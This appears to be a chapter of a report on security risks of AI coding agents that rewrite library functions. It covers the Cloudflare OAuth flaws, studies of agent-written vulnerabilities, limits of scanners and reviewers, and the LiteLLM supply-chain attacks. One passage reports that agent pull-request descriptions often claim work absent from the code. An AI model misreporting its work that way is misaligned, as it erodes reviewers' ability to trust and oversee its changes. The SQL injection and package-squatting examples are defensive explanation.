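OAuth is a standard that lets people give an application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. In 2025, Cloudflare released `workers-oauth-provider`, a library for the server side of OAuth. Claude wrote much of it, and Cloudflare's engineers reviewed the code closely and checked it against the standard. The library's author, quoted in Willison (2025), built it in a few days and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months. The author considered the project close to ideal for AI because the standard is well known and its specification is clear.

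Two flaws in the library became known in April and May 2025. When a user approves an application, the OAuth server sends the user's browser back to one of that application's addresses. The server must check that the application registered this address, first when the user gives approval and again when the application collects its access token. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, the library made only the second check, although the first is much more important. An attacker could steal a returning user's credentials if the site approved known applications automatically. Cloudflare rated the flaw's severity 6.0 out of 10.

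The other flaw, described in OpenCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), let an attacker switch off PKCE, which ensures that whoever collects the access token is the party that started the exchange. The flaw was rated 5.3. PKCE had been a second line of defence, since it began as an optional extension and became compulsory only in a later draft of the standard.

Neither check was known only to experienced maintainers. NVD calls the redirect check a basic requirement, and the OAuth standard covers it at length. The library's author thought about it a lot during the design, then "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". A new implementation has to get the documented rules right as well as the undocumented ones. The reviewers missed this error but caught others. A commenter in itsadok's thread *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (2025) mentions "one big flaw"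 in Claude's output that a less experienced engineer would probably have overlooked.

This case is weaker evidence about rewriting than vinext is. None of these accounts names an existing library that would have worked on Cloudflare's platform, and if none existed, the project wasn't a reimplementation. The author accepts responsibility for the missing redirect check, and people writing OAuth servers by hand have often made the same mistake. The case mainly shows that new security code is risky even when the specification is good and experts read every line.

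### Flaws in larger samples

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities, using a classifier to label each piece of code as written by AI or by a person. Of the flaw types most common in AI-labelled code, 62.7% concerned input validation and encoding, 20.6% concerned risky functions and code quality, and 9.6% concerned access control. The flaws were about as severe as those in human-labelled code, with a median score of 7.0 against 7.1, but attackers could reach a slightly larger share of them over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

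These figures depend on a classifier that was right only 72% of the time in a test with equal amounts of AI and human code. In that test, 71.6% of the code it labelled as AI really was (its precision), and it found 72.2% of the AI code (its recall). From these numbers, the share of human code that it wrongly labelled as AI is

$$0.722 \times \frac{1 - 0.716}{0.716} \approx 0.29$$

At that error rate, the classifier would label 29% of the files as AI-written in a project where people wrote everything. Wang and colleagues report AI shares between 25% and 45% depending on the language, so their lower figures are indistinguishable from zero. The human code in the test also dated from 2008 to 2010, and the classifier may make more mistakes on modern human code. Differences between flaw types are a little more informative than the totals, but they could arise because the classifier mistakes some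 styles of code for AI more often than others.

The two flaw types with the highest AI shares are CWE-1236, at 50.7%, and CWE-916, at 43.1%. MITRE's catalogue defines CWE-1236 as exported spreadsheet files that can contain active formulas, and CWE-916 as password hashes that are too quick to compute, which makes the passwords too easy to guess. Wang and colleagues instead describe them as badly escaped output and a broken cryptographic algorithm. A developer can introduce CWE-916 by inventing a hash function, by calling a vetted one that isn't meant for passwords, or by calling the right one with too low a setting, so the category doesn't show whether the developer reused existing code.

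*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) avoided the classifier by studying only projects in which AI agents had openly signed at least 90% of the commits and lines. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving nearly all the programming to an agent. The study used 200 web applications that were already online, chosen at random from 9,041 vibe-coded applications made with Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable.

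Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 2,125, and another agent tried to confirm these, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining reports and accepted 1,186. These affected 91% of the applications, and about two thirds were critical or high in severity. The most prominent types were broken access control, injection (where input gets executed as a command) and authentication failures.

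The number of serious flaws is high, but the study doesn't include comparable applications written by people, so it can't show how much the agents contributed. Wang and colleagues also found a different mix of flaws, with few access-control problems. Popular repositories usually have experienced maintainers who decide what each user may do, while in these applications an agent made those decisions from the start.

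Neither study separates flaws in hand-written mechanisms from flaws in the way a program uses a library. Deng and colleagues trace the flaws they found to eight recurring failures, which they group as problems of an agent's memory, objectives or knowledge. Any of these could lead to either kind of flaw. An earlier vulnerability they cite, in sites built with Lovable, fits neither kind well. The sites' databases already provided row-level security, which uses rules to determine which records each user can read, but the generated sites hadn't set up enough of these rules.

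### When the code does call a vetted library

Cryptography, where few programmers would write their own cipher, is the clearest example of how much a good library protects the programs that call it. For *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked three models to write short programs in the language Rust that encrypt and decrypt data. Every prompt named the library to use. The researchers tested two ciphers and four styles of prompt, with ten samples for each combination, then looked for known mistakes in the programs that compiled.

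| Outcome | Samples |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 184 |
| Compiled, no flaw found | 24 |
| Compiled, unsafe error handling only | 30 |
| Compiled, unsafe error handling and a critical flaw | 2 |

One of the critical flaws was an encryption key written directly into the program. The other was a reused nonce, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. If it does, an attacker can learn about the messages and possibly forge new ones. The library checks that a nonce has the right length but can't check that it is new. Both flaws were therefore in work that the library leaves to its caller. Someone who wrote the cipher by hand would also have had to handle keys and nonces correctly, in addition to implementing the cipher itself.

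Elsayed and colleagues report vulnerabilities in 32 (57%) of the programs that compiled, which sounds worse than it is. In 30 of them, the only problem was that the program stops when encryption or decryption fails. This would let an attacker crash a server by sending malformed data, but it is common in short demonstrations. The researchers also set the models to give the most predictable answer each time, so the ten samples for each combination were probably very similar.

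The compilation failures are weak evidence about current agents. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, and unlike an agent, they had only one attempt and no compiler. Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the failures to functions that don't exist, such as `generate_nonce()`. But they recommend that function in one of their own prompts, and a program that compiled also calls it, so at least some of these errors were probably faulty calls to a real function.

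For many security tasks, there is also no complete library function to call. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, examined nine mature Java systems, including the Tomcat web server and the server behind the messaging app Signal. They went through 2.1 million lines by hand and found 4,351 distinct pieces of security functionality. Only 30.8% came directly from the Java platform or an outside library. Another 43.1% were the project's own code built on top of such libraries, and 26.0% were entirely the project's own. The balance depended heavily on the task:

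| Security task | Usual source | Share from that source |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries that keep input apart from commands | External | 100% |
| Secure random numbers | External | 99.4% |
| Block ciphers | External | 93.1% |
| Session timeouts | Project's own code | 76.7% |
| Session management | Project's own code | 58.4% |
| Access control by role | Project's own code | 55.6% |

The developers of these systems used libraries for the standardised work and wrote the parts that depend on their own users and policies. Apache Iceberg, which manages large collections of data, does both. It calls Java's built-in cipher, and a few lines of its own code generate a fresh nonce for every encryption, the step that one of the Rust programs got wrong. Hermann and colleagues studied systems that people had written and maintained for years, and they didn't test whether any of this code was secure,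 so their results describe normal practice in good projects, not a safe minimum.

Once a project has its own security functions, the rest of its code relies on them heavily. Of the places in these systems where security code appears, 58.6% call the project's own security functions and 15.9% call an outside library directly. An agent that adds a feature to a mature system will therefore most often need a function from the repository, and the evidence that agents miss existing code is strongest for repository functions. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, audited applications that agents had built from scratch, so in many cases there was no earlier access check to reuse.

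## Why scanners and reviewers find rewritten code harder to check

Automated scanners and human reviewers each catch some flaws like those in vinext before attackers find them. Flaws are easier for both to catch when the code calls functions they already recognize.

### Matching by name and version

Many vulnerability scanners work from a project's software bill of materials (SBOM) and don't examine the project's own code. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which a build tool usually generates from the project's declared dependencies. Each component has an identifier that gives the package's source, name and version, such as `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. The scanner looks up each identifier in databases of security advisories. For this example, it would find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java logging library Log4j.

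A function that an agent wrote itself has no identifier, so a scanner can't match it to anything. Scanners can miss even an outright copy. Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, ran four scanners on the SBOM of a Java program that contained a renamed clone of part of Log4j. If the SBOM gave only the clone's new name, none of them reported the Log4j flaw. If it also recorded which package the clone came from, three of the four reported the flaw when the SBOM was in one common file format, but none did when it was in the other.

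Noting where the code came from wouldn't help much with a rewrite. The original's security advisories apply to copies, which share its flaws, but a rewrite has flaws of its own that few outsiders have any reason to look for. Rasheed and colleagues expect this kind of hidden code to become more common because AI code generators tend to avoid dependencies and write the code inline, though they don't measure how often this happens.

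Matching by identifier also produces false alarms. In another test by Rasheed and colleagues, all three scanners reported a vulnerable version of Log4j in a program that never ran the vulnerable code. People also often ignore warnings about dependencies. An earlier study, cited in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026), found that 81.5% of systems had not updated their vulnerable dependencies. But agent-written code that replaces a package gets no such warnings, so if a project replaces ten packages this way, its scan report gets shorter even if the new code is worse.

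### How fixes miss copied code

Nobody seems to have tracked security fixes through rewritten functions, so the closest evidence comes from copied files. He, Mockus and colleagues searched a very large archive of open-source history and found 17,314 commits in which developers had copied files into other projects and those files later turned out to contain a published vulnerability. In the 13,585 cases where they could date both the original fix and a later change to the copy, the median delay between the two was 640 days.

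One of these copies, in PointCloudLibrary, came from the compression library zlib and kept a flaw for nearly nine years after zlib's developers fixed it. Of all the copies, 47% definitely received the original fix. Developers changed up to 84% in some way that could have removed the flaw, but some of those edits may have been unrelated.

Attentive maintainers can fix copied code much faster. The developers of GDAL, a library for map data, applied a fix to their copy of the image library LibTIFF within three days, but it took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. Earlier studies found that updates to declared packages are also delayed by weeks to months. The 640-day delay is longer, but it comes from different projects, so the difference can't be attributed to copying alone.

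These were the easiest copies to find, because the researchers looked only for files that matched byte for byte. For a rewrite, a maintainer would have to notice the advisory for the original, remember that the project has its own version, and work out whether that version has the same mistake. The original patch probably wouldn't fit the new code.

According to *JC-Finder* (2025), update services such as Dependabot, which read lists of declared packages, can't detect cloned library code. The paper also describes tools that compare the code itself, including Snyk's command-line scanner, which looks for copied files, and CENTRIS, which looks for copied functions in C and C++. These tools depend on the copy still resembling the original, and *VulCoCo* (2025) warns that even superficial edits can make the origin of vulnerable code harder to recognise.

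The problem also arises when people repeat their own mistakes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that took developers several patches to remove because the same flaw occurred in several places. The researchers gave two clone detectors the first patch to see whether the detectors could find the places that developers patched later. Both struggled, possibly because the vulnerable pieces of code looked so different. If a model's rewrite is a Type-4 clone, it may look even less like the original.

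VulCoCo instead uses vectors to find code with a similar meaning, then uses a language model to judge whether each match is vulnerable. This could work better on rewrites, although its benchmark consists of synthetic examples. All such tools start from a known flaw, so they can't find a mistake that exists only in the rewrite.

### What an analyser knows about a function

Static analysers examine code without running it, and can find flaws that have no advisory. Many use taint tracking, which follows untrusted input from where it enters the program (a source) to where it could do harm (a sink), such as a database query. The analyser must also recognise which functions make the input safe along the way. These functions are called barriers in CodeQL, GitHub's analyser.

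GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* uses `mysql_real_escape_string()` as an example. This function puts a backslash before special characters so that MySQL reads them as text, not as part of a command. CodeQL comes with an entry that marks the function's output as safe from SQL injection, so CodeQL raises no alert if input passes through the function before it reaches the query.

Suppose an agent writes its own version that simply doubles every quotation mark, a common way to escape them. An attacker enters `\' OR 1=1 -- ` as a user name:

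```sql
-- quotation marks doubled by the agent's function
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '\'' OR 1=1 -- '

-- escaped by mysql_real_escape_string()
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '\\\' OR 1=1 -- '
```

By default, MySQL reads `\'` as a quotation mark inside the text. The next quotation mark in the agent's version therefore ends the text, and the database runs `OR 1=1` as a command that selects every user. The library's version keeps the whole input as text.

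CodeQL has no entry for the agent's function. It can trace the input through the function's code, but that doesn't show whether the function makes it safe, so CodeQL would normally keep treating the input as dangerous and raise an alert. The alert is correct here, but CodeQL would also raise one if the agent had handled backslashes properly. An analyser could instead rely on the function's name or contents as a sign that it makes input safe, but it might then accept a faulty sanitiser that looks correct.

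So somebody has to tell the tool which home-made functions to trust. According to GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026), this used to require custom CodeQL code, but since April a project can do it with an entry in a configuration file. Snyk's *Custom sanitizers* describes a similar feature. Taint analysis can miss a project's own security controls, but once a developer registers such a function, the tool treats the data it cleans as safe.

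This reduces false alarms, but it depends on the developer's judgement. If a developer registers the function that doubles quotation marks, CodeQL drops the correct alert along with the false ones. Developers can also register functions that return true or false, so one could register the faulty upload-folder check and hide the flaw that lets users into `uploads_old`. One correct entry from GitHub for `mysql_real_escape_string()` covers everyone who calls it, but each project has to judge its own home-made version.

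A scanner can also miss a flaw in code that calls the known function. Escaping protects only values inside quotation marks. If a developer writes `WHERE id = %s` without quotation marks around `%s`, the input `1 OR 1=1` contains nothing to escape, and the query selects every user. CodeQL would still treat the input as safe because it passed through the known escaping function.

### What a reviewer has to establish

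A human reviewer can notice such a misuse, and a call to a vetted function has only a few things to check. A rewrite takes more checking. Suppose one agent protects the upload folder with `is_relative_to()`, while another writes a 40-line function that simplifies the path and compares it piece by piece.

| To check | Call to `is_relative_to()` | 40-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is this the right function for the job? | What is the new code supposed to do in every case? |
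| Input | Did the program call `resolve()` first? | Which kinds of path does the code assume it will get? |
| Behaviour | Documented and widely used | Is every branch right, including those for `..`, symbolic links, repeated slashes and sibling folders? |
| Result | Does the program refuse the file if the answer is false? | Does the program refuse the file if the answer is false? |
| Alternative | The code already uses one | Does a suitable function already exist? |

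If the rewrite contains six independent yes-or-no conditions, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible paths through it, and each extra condition doubles that number. Nobody would trace every path, and most are probably harmless, but the reviewer has to decide which ones to skip. Python's developers and users have already done most of this checking for the library call.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that reviewers have limited attention and that the size and spread of a change affect how well they find defects. But nobody seems to have compared how long reviewers take to check a library call and an equivalent rewrite, so the size of the difference is unknown. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

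A call to an existing function can be harder to check than a rewrite. Three lines of new code can be clearer than a call to a function with a dozen options. A familiar function name can also make reviewers less careful, as may have happened with `commonprefix()` in pip.

### What the changed lines leave out

The last question in the table, whether a suitable function already exists, is especially hard to answer from a pull request. If the agent rewrites a function instead of calling it, nothing in the changed lines refers to the original, whereas a call would include its name, which the reviewer could look up.

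A text search may not find the existing function either, because the agent has probably given its own version a different name. The reviewer has to remember that the function exists, or suspect that it does and search for code that does the same job. In pyload-ng, for example, a reviewer of the archive code would have needed to know about `is_within_directory()`, a few folders away. This is less of a problem for standard-library functions, because experienced reviewers know them from other projects and tools such as Go's checkers can suggest them. To recognize that code duplicates a function inside the repository, the reviewer needs to know that project.

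This difficulty predates coding agents. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial study in which consistency with the rest of the codebase was among the hardest things for reviewers to establish. A reviewer can at least ask a human programmer whether they looked for an existing function. Agents describe their work, but these descriptions aren't always reliable. The paper also cites an analysis of 23,247 agent pull requests, in which the most common inconsistency was a description of work that wasn't in the code.

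The agent's log of searches, file views and commands would be more useful. Estes and colleagues propose giving reviewers a short extract from it, with each item linked to the step it came from. The extract would include files that the agent read but didn't change and search results that it never opened. If a search returned `is_within_directory()` and the agent ignored it, the reviewer would have a reason to ask why.

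They haven't yet tested this on reviewers. In another study they cite, giving automated reviewers the full log didn't produce the best balance between catching wrong patches and rejecting correct ones. A log also can't show a function that none of the agent's searches returned. It could still show that the agent never searched, so the reviewer would know to search.

### Comments that point beyond the change

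Reviewers do sometimes find the existing function. When an agent changed `swapParent.ts` in a project called em, the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the pull request hadn't touched. The example comes from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), which counted such comments across 2,034 GitHub repositories.

Farrag's program extracted the names in reviewers' comments and looked them up in the repository as it was before the pull request. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, 1.1% to 1.4% matched by chance.

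The program misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. In a check of 600 comments, 81.6% of the ones it flagged on agents' pull requests were correct, and it found 59.3% of those it should have flagged. Correcting for both gives

$$6.5\% \times \frac{0.816}{0.593} \approx 8.9\%$$

although the second figure is uncertain because it depends on a small number of missed comments. Only about two thirds of the confirmed references on agents' pull requests directed the author to look at, reuse, follow or update the item. Comments that specifically ask for reuse are therefore probably no more than about 6% of the total. The count also leaves out advice to use a standard-library function, because those functions aren't in the repository.

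Such comments are more common in larger repositories. The odds that a comment names an outside item rise by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 5% of comments did so in a repository with 100 code files, this factor would imply about 6.6% in one with 1,000. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and mid-sized repositories. Above 1,500 files the estimated factor is 0.97, but the interval of 0.67 to 1.41 is too wide to show whether the rise has stopped.

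Larger repositories may have more functions for reviewers to mention. They may also make it harder for a code's author to know what exists, which Farrag expected to affect agents more than people. In the main comparison, the increase with repository size was 1.15 times as steep for agents as for people. This difference was statistically detectable but just below the threshold Farrag had set in advance for a meaningful difference. A comparison within the same repository and month gave a ratio of 1.06, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.22. The study therefore found no robust difference between agent and human work.

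The review comments don't show that agents reuse code as well as people do, because a duplicate that no reviewer noticed gets no comment. Also, more than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened under their own account, and that developer may have already pointed the agent to the right functions.

In this study, project members made these comments no more often than other reviewers, even though they know the code. On agents' pull requests, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.17.

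The changes people make before merging show what they catch in practice. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 475, of which 214 (45.1%) changed between submission and merging. Among merged pull requests that the same developers made without Claude Code, 41.5% changed, which was not a significant difference.

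Of the 214 revised pull requests, 47.7% received bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes, 27.1% refactoring (restructuring that leaves behaviour the same) and 23.4% style changes. Many received more than one kind. Refactoring includes removing duplicated code. In one case, a reviewer moved start-up steps repeated across a program into a shared module. Such refactoring removed duplicates in at most 58 of the 475 merged pull requests (12%), and probably fewer, because refactoring has other purposes. The data come from Claude Code's first months, so current agents may need different corrections.

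### Who still reads the code

These comments and corrections depend on a person reading the change closely, which happens less often when agents produce more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

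| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who spots an unnecessary rewrite would normally say so in a comment, but the share of pull requests with any human comment fell by almost half. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change soon afterward with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about obvious breakage, but neither measure would detect a duplicate function that works. The researchers acknowledge that the measures also miss many defects and maintainability problems. The company encouraged heavy AI use and set no limit on spending, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

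The pattern in open source is less clear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* had review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of those by GitHub's agent Copilot, though a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that 38% had closed without meaningful human review. Those changes never entered a project, so they matter less for security than code merged without review. Estes and colleagues cite a study in which about 80% of AI-assisted pull requests from people who didn't own the code were merged without an explicit review.

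When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, both kinds of code went through about the same number of rounds, but AI-written changes took 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Lack of time now seems a better-supported explanation for missed duplicates than the one Huang and colleagues suspected, which is that reviewers relax when an agent's code looks plausible.

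*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code is a dead end because people can't keep up and are bad at spotting its errors on a screen. It proposes that an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in when that agent is unsure or the change is especially risky. This has some appeal for finding duplicates, because an agent can search the whole repository each time a function is added, which few people have time to do. Estes and colleagues cite one system in which AI reviewers that explored the repository did better than reviewers given a fixed selection of code.

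However, searching a repository doesn't guarantee finding the right function. The agents in RepoReuse could search and still missed many library functions. An AI reviewer that searches the way the code's author did could miss the same ones. In the 278,790 conversations, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, and the improvements could include pointing out duplicates. Nobody seems to have measured how many unnecessary rewrites AI reviewers catch.

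### Relying on earlier checks

Whoever reviews the code, a person or another AI, has limited time to spend on each change. Reuse lets this overseer rely on checks that others have already done. Suppose it takes time $V$ to vet a function, $c$ to check one call to it, and $r$ to check one rewrite. For $N$ places in the code that need the function, the total is

$$T_{\text{reuse}} = V + Nc \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{rewrite}} = Nr$$

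As an invented example, suppose vetting a function takes 300 minutes, checking a call to it takes 3 and checking a rewrite takes 33. Reuse and rewriting then take equally long at ten uses. At 50 uses, reuse takes 450 minutes and rewriting takes 1,650. For a standard-library function, other people have already done most of the vetting, so the overseer's own $V$ is close to zero and reuse saves time from the first call. For a repository function, the saving depends on whether somebody in the project has vetted it.

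The formula assumes that every rewrite needs a fresh check. This is reasonable for coding agents, because an agent that solves the same problem in three sessions may write three different functions. Carefully reviewing one doesn't show that the others are correct. With a shared function, each review, test and bug report adds to what people know about the same code. When agents write more custom code than overseers can examine closely, accidental or deliberate flaws are more likely to go unnoticed.

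Automated testing could make rewrites easier to check. An overseer could run the rewrite and the library function on generated inputs and look for differences, as Prefactory does. But the overseer would have to find the existing function first, and at that point calling it may be simpler than checking the rewrite.

Relying on earlier checks also causes problems when those checks were wrong. A flaw in a shared function affects every program that calls it, as Log4Shell did, and each overseer may assume that somebody else looked closely. But once people know about the flaw, they can search for the function's name to find its callers and fix the function in one place. With private rewrites, they would have to find each rewrite and test it for the same mistake.

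## When a private version is the better choice

A project that installs a package runs code from everyone who can publish new versions of that package or its dependencies. Careful review of old versions doesn't protect the project from the next one. This is the best security argument for writing a private version, and attackers demonstrated the risk twice in 2026 with the same popular package.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

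LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call over 100 language models through one interface, so it usually holds the access keys for several model providers. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, Python's public package index.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they apparently used credentials stolen through it to upload the packages directly to PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

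The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that log a user in to other computers. According to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026), the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a `.pth` file, which Python can execute every time it starts, so installing the package was enough for the malware to run.

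Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. One FutureSearch researcher received the malware through a plugin for the code editor Cursor. According to *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*, the malware launched a new Python process, which ran the `.pth` file again, and this repeated until his machine crashed. The attackers could have stayed hidden for much longer without that bug.

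PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM estimates about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the best. They work out at

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152 \text{ minutes}} \approx 783 \text{ downloads per minute}$$

compared with about 1,700 installs in a normal minute. So close to half of all installs took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is unknown, since automated systems install the same package again and again.

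LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that the company had committed to a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but never revoked the key. The malicious version had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Checking its signature wouldn't have helped, because a signature confirms that a release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, and this one did.

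### Copying only the part you need

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the March attack the same day with a post on X that began "Software horror: litellm PyPI supply chain attack" (King of Computer Media, *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning*, 2026). He argued that any installation could bring in a poisoned package from deep in the dependency tree. He therefore increasingly prefers to have a model "yoink" functionality, meaning copy it into the project, when it is simple enough (*litellm Supply Chain Attack*). Rhodes, in *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*, likewise doesn't read this as a call to avoid all dependencies, since some packages are too complex or too well audited to replace sensibly.

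Karpathy had already tried this in February, according to gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026). He used one feature of torchao, an add-on to the machine-learning library PyTorch, to train with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory and time. He asked Claude to read torchao's source and write a self-contained file with the same interface. Five minutes later he had about 150 lines that passed his tests and ran 3% faster than torchao, and he dropped torchao.

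The conditions for writing a private version were about as good as they could be. Claude had the original code to copy from and compare against, and an attacker is unlikely to control the numbers in a training run. Karpathy removed one dependency, but the new file still needs PyTorch, because the feature mostly consists of a few conversions and three calls to `torch._scaled_mm`, the vetted PyTorch function that does the difficult part.

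LiteLLM is a better example of the security benefit. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including `mistralai`, a package for calling Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack says LiteLLM was safe because it sends requests to Mistral directly, using a general web package called `httpx`. LiteLLM still depends on `httpx` being safe, but it doesn't need a separate package for every model provider.

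### Other costs of a package

Each package may also bring in others. Ding and Stevens cite a finding that one declared dependency leads to a median of 8 to 10 more. In their own sample, the worst case was a pair of packages for cloud storage, boto3 and minio, which together install 15 packages from 25 maintainer accounts. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance of taking over any one account in a year. This number is invented, and so is the assumption that the accounts are independent, but the chance of at least one takeover would then be

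$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{25} \approx 2.5\%$$

Ding and Stevens say that over 70% of the dependency code in the average Python project never runs, though the study they cite looked at machine-learning systems, which install unusually large packages. They also cite a finding that vulnerabilities are disproportionately common in the unused code. An attacker can't always reach a flaw in code that never runs, but malware in a `.pth` file runs whether or not the project uses the package.

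A model can also name a package that doesn't exist. If it often makes up the same name, an attacker can register that name on PyPI, and a developer or agent who tries to install the package gets malware instead of an error message. Ding and Stevens cite work by Spracklen and colleagues on this risk, which disappears if the model is allowed to import only the standard library. Agents rarely add dependencies in pull requests, but a single installation on a developer's machine can do harm even if the package never reaches the submitted code.

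Dependencies also cause more mundane problems. If one package needs version 1 of a library and another needs version 2, a project normally can't install both. Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) describes software that broke because C code wouldn't compile, system packages wouldn't install or nobody had pinned the version of a Python package. Swanson's *With AI, it's Cheap to Reinvent. But, Maintenance doesn't go away* (2026) adds incompatible licences and packages abandoned by their maintainers. Having a model rewrite a package may not solve a licence problem, because the original terms may still apply to any code the model copies.

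### Forty-four packages rewritten

Ding and Stevens tested how far replacement can go. Their collection, zerodep, has 44 modules, most of which reproduce the interface of a popular Python package. Each module is a single file that imports only the standard library. They include parsers for several file formats, a web client, a tool for retrying failed operations, and AES encryption.

For each module, a person specified the interface and the required behaviour, and a model, usually Claude or an OpenAI o-series model, wrote the code. In a separate session, a model wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code. Ding and Stevens also gave the new module and the original package the same inputs and compared the outputs. A small module took about ten minutes. Modules longer than 800 lines took over an hour, and a person always had to plan their architecture.

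All 44 modules passed these tests, which is less impressive than it sounds because passing was the main condition for acceptance. The results for speed were more varied:

| Speed compared with the original | Modules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice as fast | 19 | JSON with comments (75 to 115 times as fast), YAML (6 to 7 times) |
| Within a factor of two | 11 | Configuration files, XML |
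| Less than half as fast | 6 | PNG images (7 to 45 times slower), Protocol Buffers (6 to 72 times) |
| Depends on the operation | 8 | Protocols for communication between agents |

The faster modules leave out plug-in systems and other layers that the general-purpose packages need. The slower ones replace compiled code with Python. AES written entirely in Python was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the PyCryptodome package. When the same module calls the computer's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, it is 1.5 to 8 times faster than PyCryptodome. So the practical way to avoid PyCryptodome was to call another vetted implementation.

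A further test used human-written suites that the models couldn't see while generating the code. The YAML module passed 67 of 67 tests and the configuration-file module 53 of 56, but the Markdown module passed only 80 of 110, the retry module 7 of 36, and the file-locking module none of 13. For 33 of 40 modules, the suites relied on names that the specification never mentioned, so they couldn't import the code properly.

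Ding and Stevens reasonably call the missing names an omission in the specifications, not a fault in the code's behaviour. They conclude that the completeness of a specification matters more than the choice of model. This is a problem for an agent that rewrites a function in the middle of another task, because its only specification is usually its memory of the original.

Installing the 39 packages that zerodep replaces brings in 88 packages in total, from 128 maintainer accounts. Ding and Stevens count zero of each for zerodep. But a developer who downloads a zerodep module is still running someone else's code, although the copied file doesn't change until the developer updates it. The 39 packages had no known vulnerabilities in the versions tested, and Ding and Stevens report no fuzzing or security review of the replacements. Their study is good evidence that a project can rely on fewer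 suppliers, but it doesn't show whether the new code has fewer flaws.

### Who looks after the rewrite

Swanson replies that AI has made code easier to write, but somebody still has to understand the private version, test how it fails and repair its flaws. If five teams each generate their own tool for a similar problem, the company has five sets of bugs and documentation.

Swanson uses retrying failed operations as an example. A short loop will do it, but a mature library also varies the waiting times so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once, lets the caller cancel, and avoids making the same payment twice. These features are easy to leave out of a specification. Ding and Stevens also cite Commit0, an earlier benchmark in which models tried to rebuild libraries without human help. The models passed about 80% of the tests for simple libraries but almost none for networking and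 cryptography. Current models would surely do better, though vinext had serious flaws despite passing most of its tests.

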